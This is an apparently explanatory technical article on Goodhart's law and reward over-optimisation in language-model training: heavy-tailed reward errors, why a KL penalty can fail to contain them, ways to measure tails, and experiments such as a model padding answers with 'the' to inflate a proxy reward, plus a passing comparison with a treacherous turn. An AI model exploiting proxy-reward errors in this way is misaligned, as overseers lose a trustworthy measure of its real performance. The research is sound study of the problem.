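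Dependence can also help. A commenter on the 2023 post proposed elliptical distributions, in which value and error tend to be large together. For example, let V = S·A and X = S·B, where A and B are independent standard normal variables and S is an independent, positive, heavy-tailed measure of how ambitious an output is. V and X are then both heavy-tailed. At any fixed S they are normal with equal variances, so half of any score is value on average. This holds for every S, and therefore

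E[V | U = u] = u/2,

however high the score.

The post suggests that ambitious research proposals may follow a similar pattern. But one author doubted that the elliptical pattern is as natural as independence, because a feature that tricks a rater into approving an output probably doesn't also have a huge effect on the output's true value.

### Four types of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy.

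In the *regressional* type, selecting for a high score also selects for noise. A simple model of this type adds normal noise to the goal, so high scores overstate value, but value still rises as selection gets stronger. The catastrophic failure described by Kwa and colleagues is also regressional, but its noise is heavy-tailed.

*Extremal* effects arise when high scores come from situations where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an instrument may underestimate wind speeds above those it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way. Kosoy's smiling replicas are another example, as is the case with values of +1 and −1, where scores above 1 come only from bad outputs. A co-author of the 2023 post wrote that extremal effects are probably more important overall, but weren't what the post set out to model.

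The *causal* type requires someone to intervene rather than select. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering them, without teaching students anything. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) divides the causal relationships behind such failures into three structures, including one in which a hidden factor influences both the goal and the proxy.

In the *adversarial* type, another agent exploits the proxy. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator selects options with a high U = V + X. An agent that knows this first picks the options where the product of X and the score on its own goal is large. If X is negative as often as positive, this step alone doesn't help the agent on average, because the options with negative X score badly on its goal. But the regulator then keeps the options with the highest U, which mostly have positive X, and these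 tend to serve the agent's goal.

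## Why a KL penalty does not contain heavy-tailed error

Thresholds and best-of-n select among outputs that the base policy already produces. Training changes how likely each output is, and developers use the KL penalty to limit that change. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, the penalty does little to contain the error, because some policies earn an enormous average proxy reward at a KL divergence close to zero while their outputs are hardly better than the base policy's.

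### What the penalty measures

Write π₀(y) for the probability of output y under the base policy and π(y) for its probability under the trained policy. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs. In words, it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become and averages this over the outputs of the trained policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose training removes the worse half of the base policy's outputs and doubles the probability of the rest. Every output that remains then has a log-ratio of ln 2, so the KL is 0.69 nats. KL is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

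KL is infinite if the trained policy produces anything the base policy never would. But, as *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out, the trained policy doesn't have to keep producing everything the base policy does.

Training from human feedback usually aims to maximise

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E_π is the average under the trained policy and β is the price of one nat in points of reward. Some developers instead choose a target for the KL and adjust β during training to stay near it.

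*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this method, uses the penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from the outputs on which the reward model is valid, and to keep the outputs varied. In the tasks where people judged only the style of a text, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. Kwa and colleagues regard limiting the effect of reward errors as the penalty's main purpose. The hope is that the errors are small near the base policy, so a policy that stays close to it can't exploit them much.

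### A large reward for almost no KL

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that a small KL divergence does not limit the mean reward when the reward is heavy-tailed. If the reward has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean under the base policy, then for any target M, however high, and any budget ε, however small, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

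The proof constructs one after shifting the reward so that its mean is zero. Let F̄ be the tail function of the shifted reward. For a number c and a threshold t larger than c, the construction raises the total probability of rewards above t from F̄(t) to c/t and lowers the total probability of the rest to 1 − c/t. It keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same.

The new mean is

(1 − c/t) · E[U | U ≤ t] + (c/t) · E[U | U > t],

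where both conditional averages are those of the base policy. Rewards above t average more than t, so they contribute more than c. The average of the rewards up to t approaches the overall mean, zero, as t grows. The new mean is therefore at least about c for large t.

The KL is simple to calculate because every reward in a group has the same probability ratio:

KL = (1 − c/t) · ln[(1 − c/t) / (1 − F̄(t))] + (c/t) · ln[c / (t·F̄(t))].

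The part for rewards up to t vanishes as t grows, because the ratio inside its logarithm tends to 1. For the rewards above t, the heavy tail matters. However small a positive number a is, a heavy tail eventually stands above exp(−at), so ln(1/F̄(t)) is less than at. (If the tail falls unevenly, this holds at some arbitrarily large values of t, which is enough.) Since c/t is less than 1, the cost of these rewards is then less than

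(c/t) · at = ca.

This holds for every a, so the cost goes to zero.

The table shows how quickly this happens for the scorer that makes one large error in a thousand outputs, using c = 10. For large t, its score exceeds t with probability about t⁻³/1000. The average reward is 15 instead of 10 because scores above t average 1.5t. The last column gives √(2·KL), the most that a normally distributed reward with standard deviation 1 could gain for the same KL.

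| Threshold t | Outputs above t under the new policy | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) | Limit for a normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 15 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 0.027 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |

In the bottom row, outputs scoring above a million have become more likely by a factor of 10¹⁶, and their new probability is 1 in 100,000. They add to the KL divergence this probability times the logarithm of that factor, which is about 37. They add to the average reward the same probability times their full reward, which is more than a million.

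A larger c gives a larger average reward. With c = 1,000 and t = 1 billion, the average reward is 1,500 and the KL is 0.00005 nats. Kwa and colleagues plot a case in which c grows slowly with t, so the average reward rises without limit while the KL falls to zero.

With lighter tails, the same construction requires a large KL divergence. For an exponential reward with mean 1, ln(1/F̄(t)) equals t, and the divergence tends to c nats. A gain of 10 points then requires about 10 nats, however high the threshold is. For a normal reward with standard deviation 1, ln(1/F̄(t)) is about t²/2, so the divergence is about ct/2, which grows with the threshold.

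Researchers in risk analysis had met the same problem earlier. They often look for the worst average loss among all models within some KL distance of a reference model. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) found in *What's in a ball?* that if the reference model is heavy-tailed, some models within that distance have an infinite average loss, however small the distance is.

Suppose the reference is a Pareto distribution with tail x⁻³, and the alternative is a Pareto distribution with tail x⁻¹, which has an infinite mean. The KL of the alternative from the reference is only 2 − ln 3, or 0.90 nats. If we draw from the alternative 1% of the time and from the reference otherwise, the mean is still infinite, but the KL is at most 1% of 0.90, or 0.009 nats. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) uses the same fact to argue that KL distances are unsuitable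 for bounding extreme losses. If the reference is exponential instead, a finite KL essentially requires a finite mean.

### The best value of the objective

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and it shows why the exponential is the dividing line. Let

Z = E₀[exp(U/β)],

where E₀ is the average under the base policy. If Z is finite, define a new policy by multiplying the base probability of each output by exp(U/β) and dividing by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

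π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

This operation is exponential tilting. Substituting π* into the definition of KL gives, for any policy π with a finite mean reward and a finite KL,

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The last KL is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*. So no policy can do better than β ln Z, and π* reaches it. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this result from the same fact. The general version is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) adds that for the tilted policy to reach the best value, the average of |U|·exp(U/β) under the base policy must also be finite.

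If Z is infinite, the objective has no upper limit. When every reward above some cap is lowered to that cap, the objective has a finite maximum, and the policy that reaches it scores at least as high with the true rewards. As the cap rises, this maximum grows without limit.

Z is the average of exp(sU) from the equivalent test for heavy tails, with s = 1/β. So the objective is unbounded for every β, however large, exactly when the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail.

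For a real language model, with its finitely many outputs, Z is finite. But consider a policy that always produces one particular output y. Its KL is ln(1/π₀(y)), so the best value of the objective is at least

U(y) − β · ln(1/π₀(y)).

If an output has a reward of a million and a base probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the best achievable penalized reward with β = 1 is at least 999,000. The penalty fails in practice if some rewards are far larger than β times the KL divergence, in nats, needed to reach them.

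### What a light tail guarantees

Rearranging the same formula gives a ceiling on the average reward of any policy. For every β,

E_π[U] ≤ β · KL(π‖π₀) + β ln E₀[exp(U/β)].

If U has a light upper tail, the last term is finite for a large enough β, so a limit on the KL also limits the reward. If β grows slowly enough as the KL goes to zero, this upper bound approaches the base policy's average. With a light tail, then, a small KL allows at most a small gain, which is the part of Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 2 that matters here.

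For a normal reward with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the last term equals σ²/(2β). Choosing the β that makes the ceiling lowest gives

E_π[U] ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π‖π₀)),

which is the limit in the table. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the same bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than normal. The bound depends only on how the reward is distributed under the base policy, so no cleverer training algorithm can beat it. Only fatter tails can. Mroueh presents this as room for greater improvement, but if the fat tail comes from errors, the extra reward is error too.

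### From rewards to language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training adjusts the probabilities of the next token. Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues shows that a model can still reach the extreme distributions of Theorem 1. The theorem applies when each action has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions, because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and the reward model scores the finished answer.

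The construction first reweights whole answers. As before, it multiplies the probability of every answer scoring above t by one factor and the probability of every other answer by another. Answers with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL between the original and reweighted distributions of answers equals the KL between the corresponding distributions of rewards.

Next-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over complete answers. To reproduce the new distribution, each token's probability must equal its conditional probability under that distribution, given the text so far. The KL for whole answers is the sum of the average KLs at each token. This sum is close to zero, so each average is too.

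Corollary 1 brings in the true value V. Suppose V is light-tailed under the base policy but errors make the proxy reward U heavy-tailed. Then there are policies for which

- the KL goes to zero,
- the average of U goes to infinity, and
- the average of V approaches a value no higher than the base policy's.

Unlike the results on selection by threshold, this one doesn't require value and error to be independent. If V is standard normal, a KL of 0.0004 nats can't change its average by more than 0.03. So in the bottom row of the table, the true value barely changes even though the proxy reward rises by 15.

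The average of V could even fall, because a light upper tail only stops it from rising. If V has a heavy lower tail, so that disasters are rare but can be of almost any size, a policy could make them slightly more common and lower its average V by any amount with almost no KL divergence.

### Independent errors with light tails

Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers the good case, in which value V and error are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The average V of the best policy should then grow without limit as β falls to zero. Their proof appears circular, because its last step assumes the conclusion that the average of V is infinite. Exponential tilting gives a sound proof if both tails are lighter than every exponential.

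Under the tilted policy, the density of V is proportional to

f_V(v) · exp(v/β) · E₀[exp(X/β) | V = v].

The last factor measures how much the errors at a given true value add to the tilt. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) finds a similar factor when a reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious component. If X is independent of V, the factor is the same for every v and cancels. V then has the same distribution as if the developer had optimised V directly at the same β.

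It remains to show that this tilt raises V without limit. The KL between the tilted and original distributions of V is

E*[V]/β − ln E₀[exp(V/β)],

where E* is the average under the tilted policy. This KL can't be negative, so E*[V] is at least β ln E₀[exp(V/β)]. For any number c, the outputs with V above c contribute at least exp(c/β) · Pr(V > c) to that last average. Therefore

E*[V] ≥ c − β · ln(1/Pr(V > c)).

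As β falls to zero, the subtracted term vanishes and the average of V ends up at least c. Since c can be any number, the average has no upper limit.

If value and error are both normal with standard deviation 1, the tilt raises the mean of each by 1/β and produces a KL divergence of 1/β² nats. At a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, true value and error each rise by 0.47 points on average.

The argument breaks down if the error is exactly exponential, even though the exponential counts as light-tailed. Let V be standard normal and X exponential with mean 1. Then the tilted averages are 1/β for V and β/(β − 1) for X, which gives

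| β | Average true value | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 101 |

At β = 1 the average of exp(X/β) becomes infinite and no best policy exists. Lowering β towards 1 raises the true value only up to 1, the same limit that threshold selection reaches with this error. Theorem 4 can't hold here as stated, because it lets β fall to zero.

The breakdown can also be sudden, because a light-tailed reward can start to behave like a heavy-tailed one once the KL passes a certain level. Suppose the reward is the smaller of an exponential variable with mean 1 and a Pareto variable with tail x⁻³. At β = 1 the tilted policy still exists, with an average reward of 1.2 and a KL of 0.28 nats. But tilting has cancelled the exponential part of the tail and left a power law, so the reward is heavy-tailed under the tilted policy. Theorem 1 then applies with that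 policy as the starting point. Each further point of reward requires about one more nat of KL relative to the original base policy, and it comes from ever rarer and more extreme outputs. *Measuring Model Risk* (2013) describes cases of this type in finance, where no distribution within the permitted KL distance attains the worst loss.

Theorem 4 also requires the error to be independent of the value V. Its printed statement omits this condition, but the paper's discussion lists it. In the earlier example, V is +1 or −1 and only the bad outputs have normally distributed errors. With penalty weight β and s = 1/β, tilting multiplies the probability of good outputs by eˢ and that of bad ones by exp(−s + s²/2), before rescaling. The average of V is 0.64 at β = 1, peaks at 0.76 at β = 1/2, falls to 0 at β = 1/4, and is almost −1 at β = 1/6. A weak penalty can therefore lead to bad outputs even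 when both the value and the error are light-tailed.

### Would training find these policies?

Theorems 1 and 3 show that low-KL policies with extreme rewards exist, but not that training would lead to one. Kwa and colleagues write that these policies are one family among many that do well on the objective, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that reward and KL both go to infinity, which could allow V to grow too.

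A fixed penalty per nat would not keep the KL small in the one-in-a-thousand example. With t = 1,000 and β = 1, the policy that exceeds t in 1% of its outputs has an average reward of 15. Exceeding t almost every time would raise the average to about 1,500 with a KL of only 28 nats, so a successful optimiser would make that change.

The effect on V then depends on which outputs are available. Suppose β is still 1 and no error can exceed a million, so that a best policy exists. Nearly every output of that policy has an error close to a million, and its KL is about 61 nats. Tilting still raises the average of V by 1, because V and X are independent. This gain requires some of the outputs with the largest errors to be good, so it is impossible if all of them are gibberish.

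#### A fixed KL budget

Kwa and colleagues expect a worse result if developers cap the KL or adjust β to hold it at a target. By Theorem 2, a light-tailed V can then rise only a limited amount, and they think it probably hardly rises at all. Their argument uses a toy model in which an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large that error is. Once the average reward is large, lowering quality frees KL that can raise the reward more elsewhere.

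For example, raising the average of a standard normal V from 0 to 1 requires half a nat of KL divergence and adds one point of reward. Using the same half nat on errors above 1,000 would raise their frequency from 1% to about 3% and add about 30 points.

When errors are at most a million and KL divergence is limited to one nat, the exact optimal policy produces errors close to a million in about 2% of its outputs. Its average proxy reward is around 22,000, but the average of V rises by only 0.00005. If the proxy had no error, the same nat would raise V by 1.4. So for the same errors, a fixed penalty per nat can improve the true value, while under a fixed limit almost all of the divergence goes toward increasing error.

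Kwa and colleagues give another case in which V would hardly improve. Suppose a developer applies a bounded function, such as an S-shaped curve, to the *average* reward and then subtracts the KL. (The paper prints a plus sign before the KL, but the argument only works with a minus.) Once the average is high, more reward adds almost nothing, so the developer can only improve the objective by reducing the KL. Every policy close to the optimum then has a KL near zero, and by Theorem 2 its V is hardly above the base policy's.

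#### Finding the rare outputs

Training can only reinforce outputs that it samples. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the base policy scores above 1,000 about once in 10¹² outputs, and a run that samples a million outputs would typically produce no error much above 10. To reach larger errors, training would need a series of gradual changes to the outputs that each increase the error.

A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* raised the related objection that rare outputs with rewards large enough to change the policy must turn up during training, where developers could easily catch them as outliers. A model might avoid this by working out the reward function and producing such outputs without having tried them before, but the commenter considered that much more speculative. The author accepted the criticism and changed a claim that detection would be "impossible" to "difficult",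 but still worried about future training methods that optimise better and are harder to inspect, for instance if an agent simulates situations internally.

Detection after training could be harder. A policy that matches the base policy in all but one output in 100,000 would pass most spot checks. The post compares this pattern with a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it has a chance to seize control, but describes the two as very different. Unlike a treacherous turn, the rare outputs don't require an AI system to have its own aims or understand its situation, and their frequency is unrelated to when a takeover would succeed.

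#### Experiments with artificial heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tried to produce the effect in a real training run. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the penalty during training, with the KL target set to 0.5, and did not clip the rewards.

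Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later its answers consisted mostly of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Training could easily move toward these answers step by step, since each additional "the" could change the error. The final answers were also plainly broken, unlike nearly all outputs of a policy that exploits an error once in 100,000 outputs. Kwa and colleagues say the result depends on the training settings and don't claim it is inevitable.

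Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each training reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This changes the gaps between rewards but not their order.

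With a KL penalty at β = 1 and these heavier tails, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards, instead of raising them to a power, gave the same pattern.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the reward unchanged but trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. Under the KL penalty, the reward again kept rising while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell.

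In both experiments, the decline came as the KL grew. The results therefore support the claim that a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient can fail to prevent over-optimisation when rewards are heavy-tailed. However, the experiments did not produce the policies described in Theorem 1, which have extreme reward and a KL close to zero.

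## How to tell whether a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed

The harm from optimising a flawed score depends partly on the tail of the error distribution. Ordinary tests of reward models reveal little about that tail because they average over many outputs, and the largest errors are rare.

### Average accuracy and the largest error

A common test counts how often the reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The scorer that makes one large error in a thousand outputs ranks 99.93% of random pairs correctly. Its errors have no upper limit, but if we replace each one with an error of exactly 1.5, their average size, it still ranks 99.93% correctly. The highest-scoring of a million outputs would then usually have a true value above 3, whereas with the unlimited errors its true value averages about 0.4.

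The largest error in a test set grows with the size of the set, but slowly. A test of 10,000 outputs contains about ten errors, the largest near 2. The largest error is near 10 in a million outputs and near 100 in a billion. A search over many more outputs than the test contains will therefore include errors far larger than any in the test.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which outputs matter for best-of-n. Let u be the share of outputs that score below a given output, and let Q(u) be the average true value of outputs at that rank. The expected true value of the winner is then

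∫ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ is concentrated near u = 1, so at n = 64 about half of all winners come from the top 1% of scores. A fault that affects only the top 0.01% of scores can change the winner's expected value by at most 0.1% of the range of V when n is 10, but by up to 63% when n is 10,000.

A sample therefore can't show that larger batches are safe. In one simulation where the errors had a power-law tail of index 30, the winner's true value kept rising up to n = 512, the largest batch tested, although in theory it must eventually fall back.

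The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so stretching the scores without reordering them doesn't change the result. For example, replacing every score U with exp(U) would turn normal scores into lognormal ones, but best-of-n would still pick the same samples. A heavy tail in the raw scores is therefore not evidence by itself that best-of-n will fail. Training under a KL penalty is different because it depends on the size of the rewards.

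Gui and colleagues propose measuring the average true value of the top-ranked outputs and subtracting the average for all outputs. A negative result means that the top-ranked outputs are worse than average. Someone has to check the outputs' true value, but they can concentrate on outputs with high scores. In the one-in-a-thousand example, 100 random outputs have about a 10% chance of containing an error, while about a third of the 100 highest-scoring outputs in a million contain one.

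### Quantile plots

A quantile plot compares a sample with a reference distribution. To make one, Nair and colleagues sort the n values and pair the i-th largest with the value that the reference distribution exceeds with probability i/(n + 1). The points lie near the line y = x if the reference fits, and near some other straight line if only its mean or scale is wrong.

The exponential is a useful reference because it lies on the boundary between light and heavy tails. With the sample on the vertical axis, the plot of a heavy-tailed sample keeps getting steeper towards the right, and the plot of a normal sample flattens. For 999 draws, the recipe gives these typical values:

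| Rank of the draw | Exponential, mean 1 | Standard normal | Pareto, tail x⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100th largest | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10th largest | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Largest | 6.9 | 3.1 | 10 |

The normal sample is easy to tell from the other two. The exponential and Pareto samples are almost the same at the 100th and 10th ranks, so the evidence for a heavy tail comes from fewer than ten draws. Even the largest draw isn't decisive, because the largest of 999 exponential draws exceeds 10 about 4% of the time.

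### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator, which B. M. Hill published in 1975, estimates the index α of a power-law tail. If Y follows a Pareto distribution with minimum xₘ and index α, then ln(Y/xₘ) is exponential with mean 1/α. The estimator therefore averages ln(Y/xₘ) over the sample and takes the reciprocal.

Real data rarely follow a Pareto distribution throughout, so the Hill estimator uses only the k largest values and treats the next one down as the minimum. *Package {heavytails}*, a piece of statistical software that cites Nair and colleagues' book, computes it as

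α̂ = 1 / [(1/k) · Σ ln(Y₍ᵢ₎ / Y₍ₖ₊₁₎)],

where Y₍₁₎ is the largest value, Y₍₂₎ the next largest, and the sum runs from i = 1 to k. If the three largest values are 8, 4 and 2 and the fourth is 1, the logarithms are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69. They average 1.39, so α̂ is 0.72.

A small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k brings in values from outside the tail. Analysts therefore plot α̂ against k in a Hill plot and look for a range where it levels off. *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) warns of several practical difficulties and finds that another way of plotting the estimates reveals more unless the data are truly Pareto.

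The estimator returns a value of α even when the tail is light. For 30,000 exponential draws, it gives an α of about 3.1 from the top 3,000, 5.5 from the top 300 and 7.8 from the top 30. This steady rise is the only sign that there is no power law. Adding 10 to every draw would raise the estimate from the top 300 from 5.5 to about 16. This is a problem for reward models, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preferences they predict.

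A Hill plot also can't rule out every heavy tail. In the simulated examples in Entropic Thoughts' *Various Hill Plots*, the plots level off for Pareto and Cauchy data, which both have power-law tails. The lognormal is heavy-tailed too, but its plots look much like the normal and exponential ones. So a plot that never levels off is evidence against a power law, but it doesn't show that the tail is light.

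Nair and colleagues warn about other ways of fitting power laws, including the popular method of fitting a straight line to a histogram with logarithmic scales on both axes. The Pareto density is a straight line on such a graph. But when they applied the method to 500 exponential draws, they got an R² of 0.84, which looks like a good fit, and an estimated index of 0.4. A good fit therefore doesn't confirm a power law, though a poor fit is a reason to reject one. They recommend combining several methods, concentrating on the tail, and comparing the power law with alternatives.

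*Cozy Catastrophes* (2012), a blog post by a co-author of a well-known study of power laws, describes the results of such comparisons. The study examined 24 quantities that other researchers had said followed power laws. It rejected a power law for seven of them and found good support for only one, the frequency of words. The data ruled out a lognormal for only one quantity. For some quantities, a power law fitted only with an exponential cut-off, which makes the tail light.

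### Tests of two reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues applied these methods to two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts that Llama 2 7B-chat had generated.

| Reward model | Texts scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Close to normal |
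| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences | Ambiguous: heavier than normal, with an outlier on the exponential plot |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 generated texts | Close to normal |

In the ambiguous case, the Hill estimate was around 0.20 at high rewards. If this is 1/α, the form many authors report, the index is 5. But the exponential draws above gave 5.5 from their top 300, so this number alone isn't enough to tell a power law from a light tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the generated texts, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. For those texts, the Hill estimate never settled and the exponential plot bent downwards. The bend is better evidence of a light tail, because the Hill estimate can also fail to settle for a lognormal, which is heavy-tailed.

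These samples reach only about as far as the top 1 in 16,000 or 30,000 outputs. The one-in-a-thousand scorer would probably pass the same test. Among 16,000 of its outputs, about 16 would contain errors, the largest around 2.5. About one output would score above 4, compared with an expected 0.5 if there were no errors, and few people would notice that difference on a quantile plot.

To look further out, Kwa and colleagues searched directly for texts that Starling would score highly. The best had a reward of 2.24, about 2.6 above the average for Llama's own texts, and Llama's probability of writing it was e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

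0.01 · (1,340 − 4.6) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. (The printed calculation subtracts a base reward of 0.3329, but the gain it states requires a base reward of −0.3329.) With the same KL, a policy could instead produce only the best one in 600,000 of Llama's outputs, which would raise the reward far more. The search therefore found nothing like the cheap, extreme rewards that make a KL penalty fail.

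It also can't exclude them. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, and a better search might find higher rewards.

#### Heavy tails with finitely many inputs

A language model has only finitely many possible outputs, so the relevant property is the tail's shape over the range that optimisation can reach. One way to describe this shape is by the KL divergence needed per point of reward. Keeping only outputs that score above x requires a KL divergence of ln(1/F̄(x)) nats, or about ln(1/F̄(x))/x nats per point.

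The number of nats needed to gain one more point at x is constant for an exponential reward and rises with x for a normal one. In the one-in-a-thousand example, it falls from about 1.4 at x = 10 to 0.03 at x = 1,000. If errors were capped at a million, the tail would be light in the strict sense, but each further point would still take fewer nats than the last almost all the way to the cap.

Starling's best text required about 520 nats for each point of reward above the average. Other texts may reach the same reward with fewer nats, so this is only an upper limit on the nats needed per point at that level.

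### From light-tailed scores to light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues measured the proxy reward U, but most of their results concern the error X. They take a light-tailed U as strong evidence that X is light-tailed too. U could be light-tailed while V and X are both heavy-tailed, but they expect this to be unusual.

If value and error are independent, a short argument proves the inference for the upper tail. Choose a number c such that V is above −c at least half the time. Whenever X exceeds t + c and V is above −c, the score exceeds t. Therefore

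Pr(U > t) ≥ ½ · Pr(X > t + c).

The error's tail is then at most twice the score's tail, shifted by a constant, so if the score U has a light tail, the error X must have one too.

If a reward model's errors are not independent of the true values, its scores can be light-tailed even when its errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a model writes programs whose scores are normally distributed, but a few programs contain a hidden fault that the scorer misses. Each faulty program receives an ordinary score despite having a very low true value. If the damage from these faults has a power-law tail, the error does too, and no measurement of the scores alone could reveal it.

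Such errors make selection harmful only if faults are more common among the highest-scoring programs. If faults are equally common at every score, selecting high scores won't make them more frequent.

Whether a policy can receive an extreme reward at almost no KL divergence depends only on the tail of U under the base policy, so the tests of Starling's and Pythia's scores give direct evidence about this. They are much weaker evidence about what optimisation would do to V.

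### True performance can still fall

Earlier experiments had found that heavy optimisation lowers true performance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true value. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to imitate human preferences too complex for the proxy to capture.

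The gold score rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then declined as the divergence grew further. Larger proxies and more training data reduced this decline. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies. At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score.

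*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers found the same rise and fall with methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

The decline seems to conflict with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues measured, because independent, light-tailed errors should let true value keep rising. They favor the explanation that the errors depend on true value. Outputs with large errors may have features that the proxy rewards but people dislike. They also suggest that a stronger search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI had heavy-tailed errors while open ones don't.

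Best-of-n results can help distinguish some of these explanations. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of value and the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal errors, the winner's true value never declines as n grows. A decline therefore means that the error depends on value or that its density has a different shape, and only dependence can bring true value below the base policy's average.

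### Measurements since 2024

Researchers have since published several measurements of reward scores, but few of errors. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) collected rewards for various prompts and models. The main part of the distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues write that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts.

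*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also treats rewards as close to normal. It shows that, under this assumption, the highest of n rewards nearly follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard limiting distribution for maxima, once n reaches 32. The test uses simulated normal draws, so it checks the Gumbel approximation but not whether a reward model's outputs are close to normal.

A good Gumbel fit to real rewards wouldn't prove that their tail is light either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) lists the three possible limits: Gumbel for light tails such as the normal, Fréchet for heavy tails such as the Pareto, and Weibull for bounded variables such as the beta. But the lognormal is heavy-tailed and its limit is also Gumbel. Nair and colleagues leave the proof as an exercise in their book.

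The tail can also change during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model with meaningless tokens, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's under a KL penalty. The sample average of exp(sU) grew faster with s than it would for a normal variable. An exponential tail would produce the same result, so this doesn't establish a heavy tail. It does show that measurements under the base policy may not describe the rewards a trained policy receives.

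Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test, because the true value V is known. If wrong answers have V = 0, their scores are pure error. Gui and colleagues recommend taking the scores of low-value answers and plotting the logarithm of their tail function, which is the fraction of scores above each threshold. The plot is a straight line if the tail is exponential and a curve that flattens if it is heavy.

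They also looked for declines in best-of-n on real answers. In a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt, they examined 65 combinations of task and reward model across several subjects. Failures in the tail were rare, and all were in code generation. On these tasks, ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their tail measurement at predicting where smaller batches would help. But 32 answers per prompt are too few to show what happens in batches of thousands.

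A second experiment used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy. When one of them, Tulu, was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The answers Tulu scored in the top 1% were correct more often than average when it was given the question, but less often than average when it was not.

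None of these 2025 and 2026 studies measures the errors of the reward models that the leading companies use for their current systems. There is still little direct evidence about the tails of reward errors.

### Forecasting rare outputs from small samples

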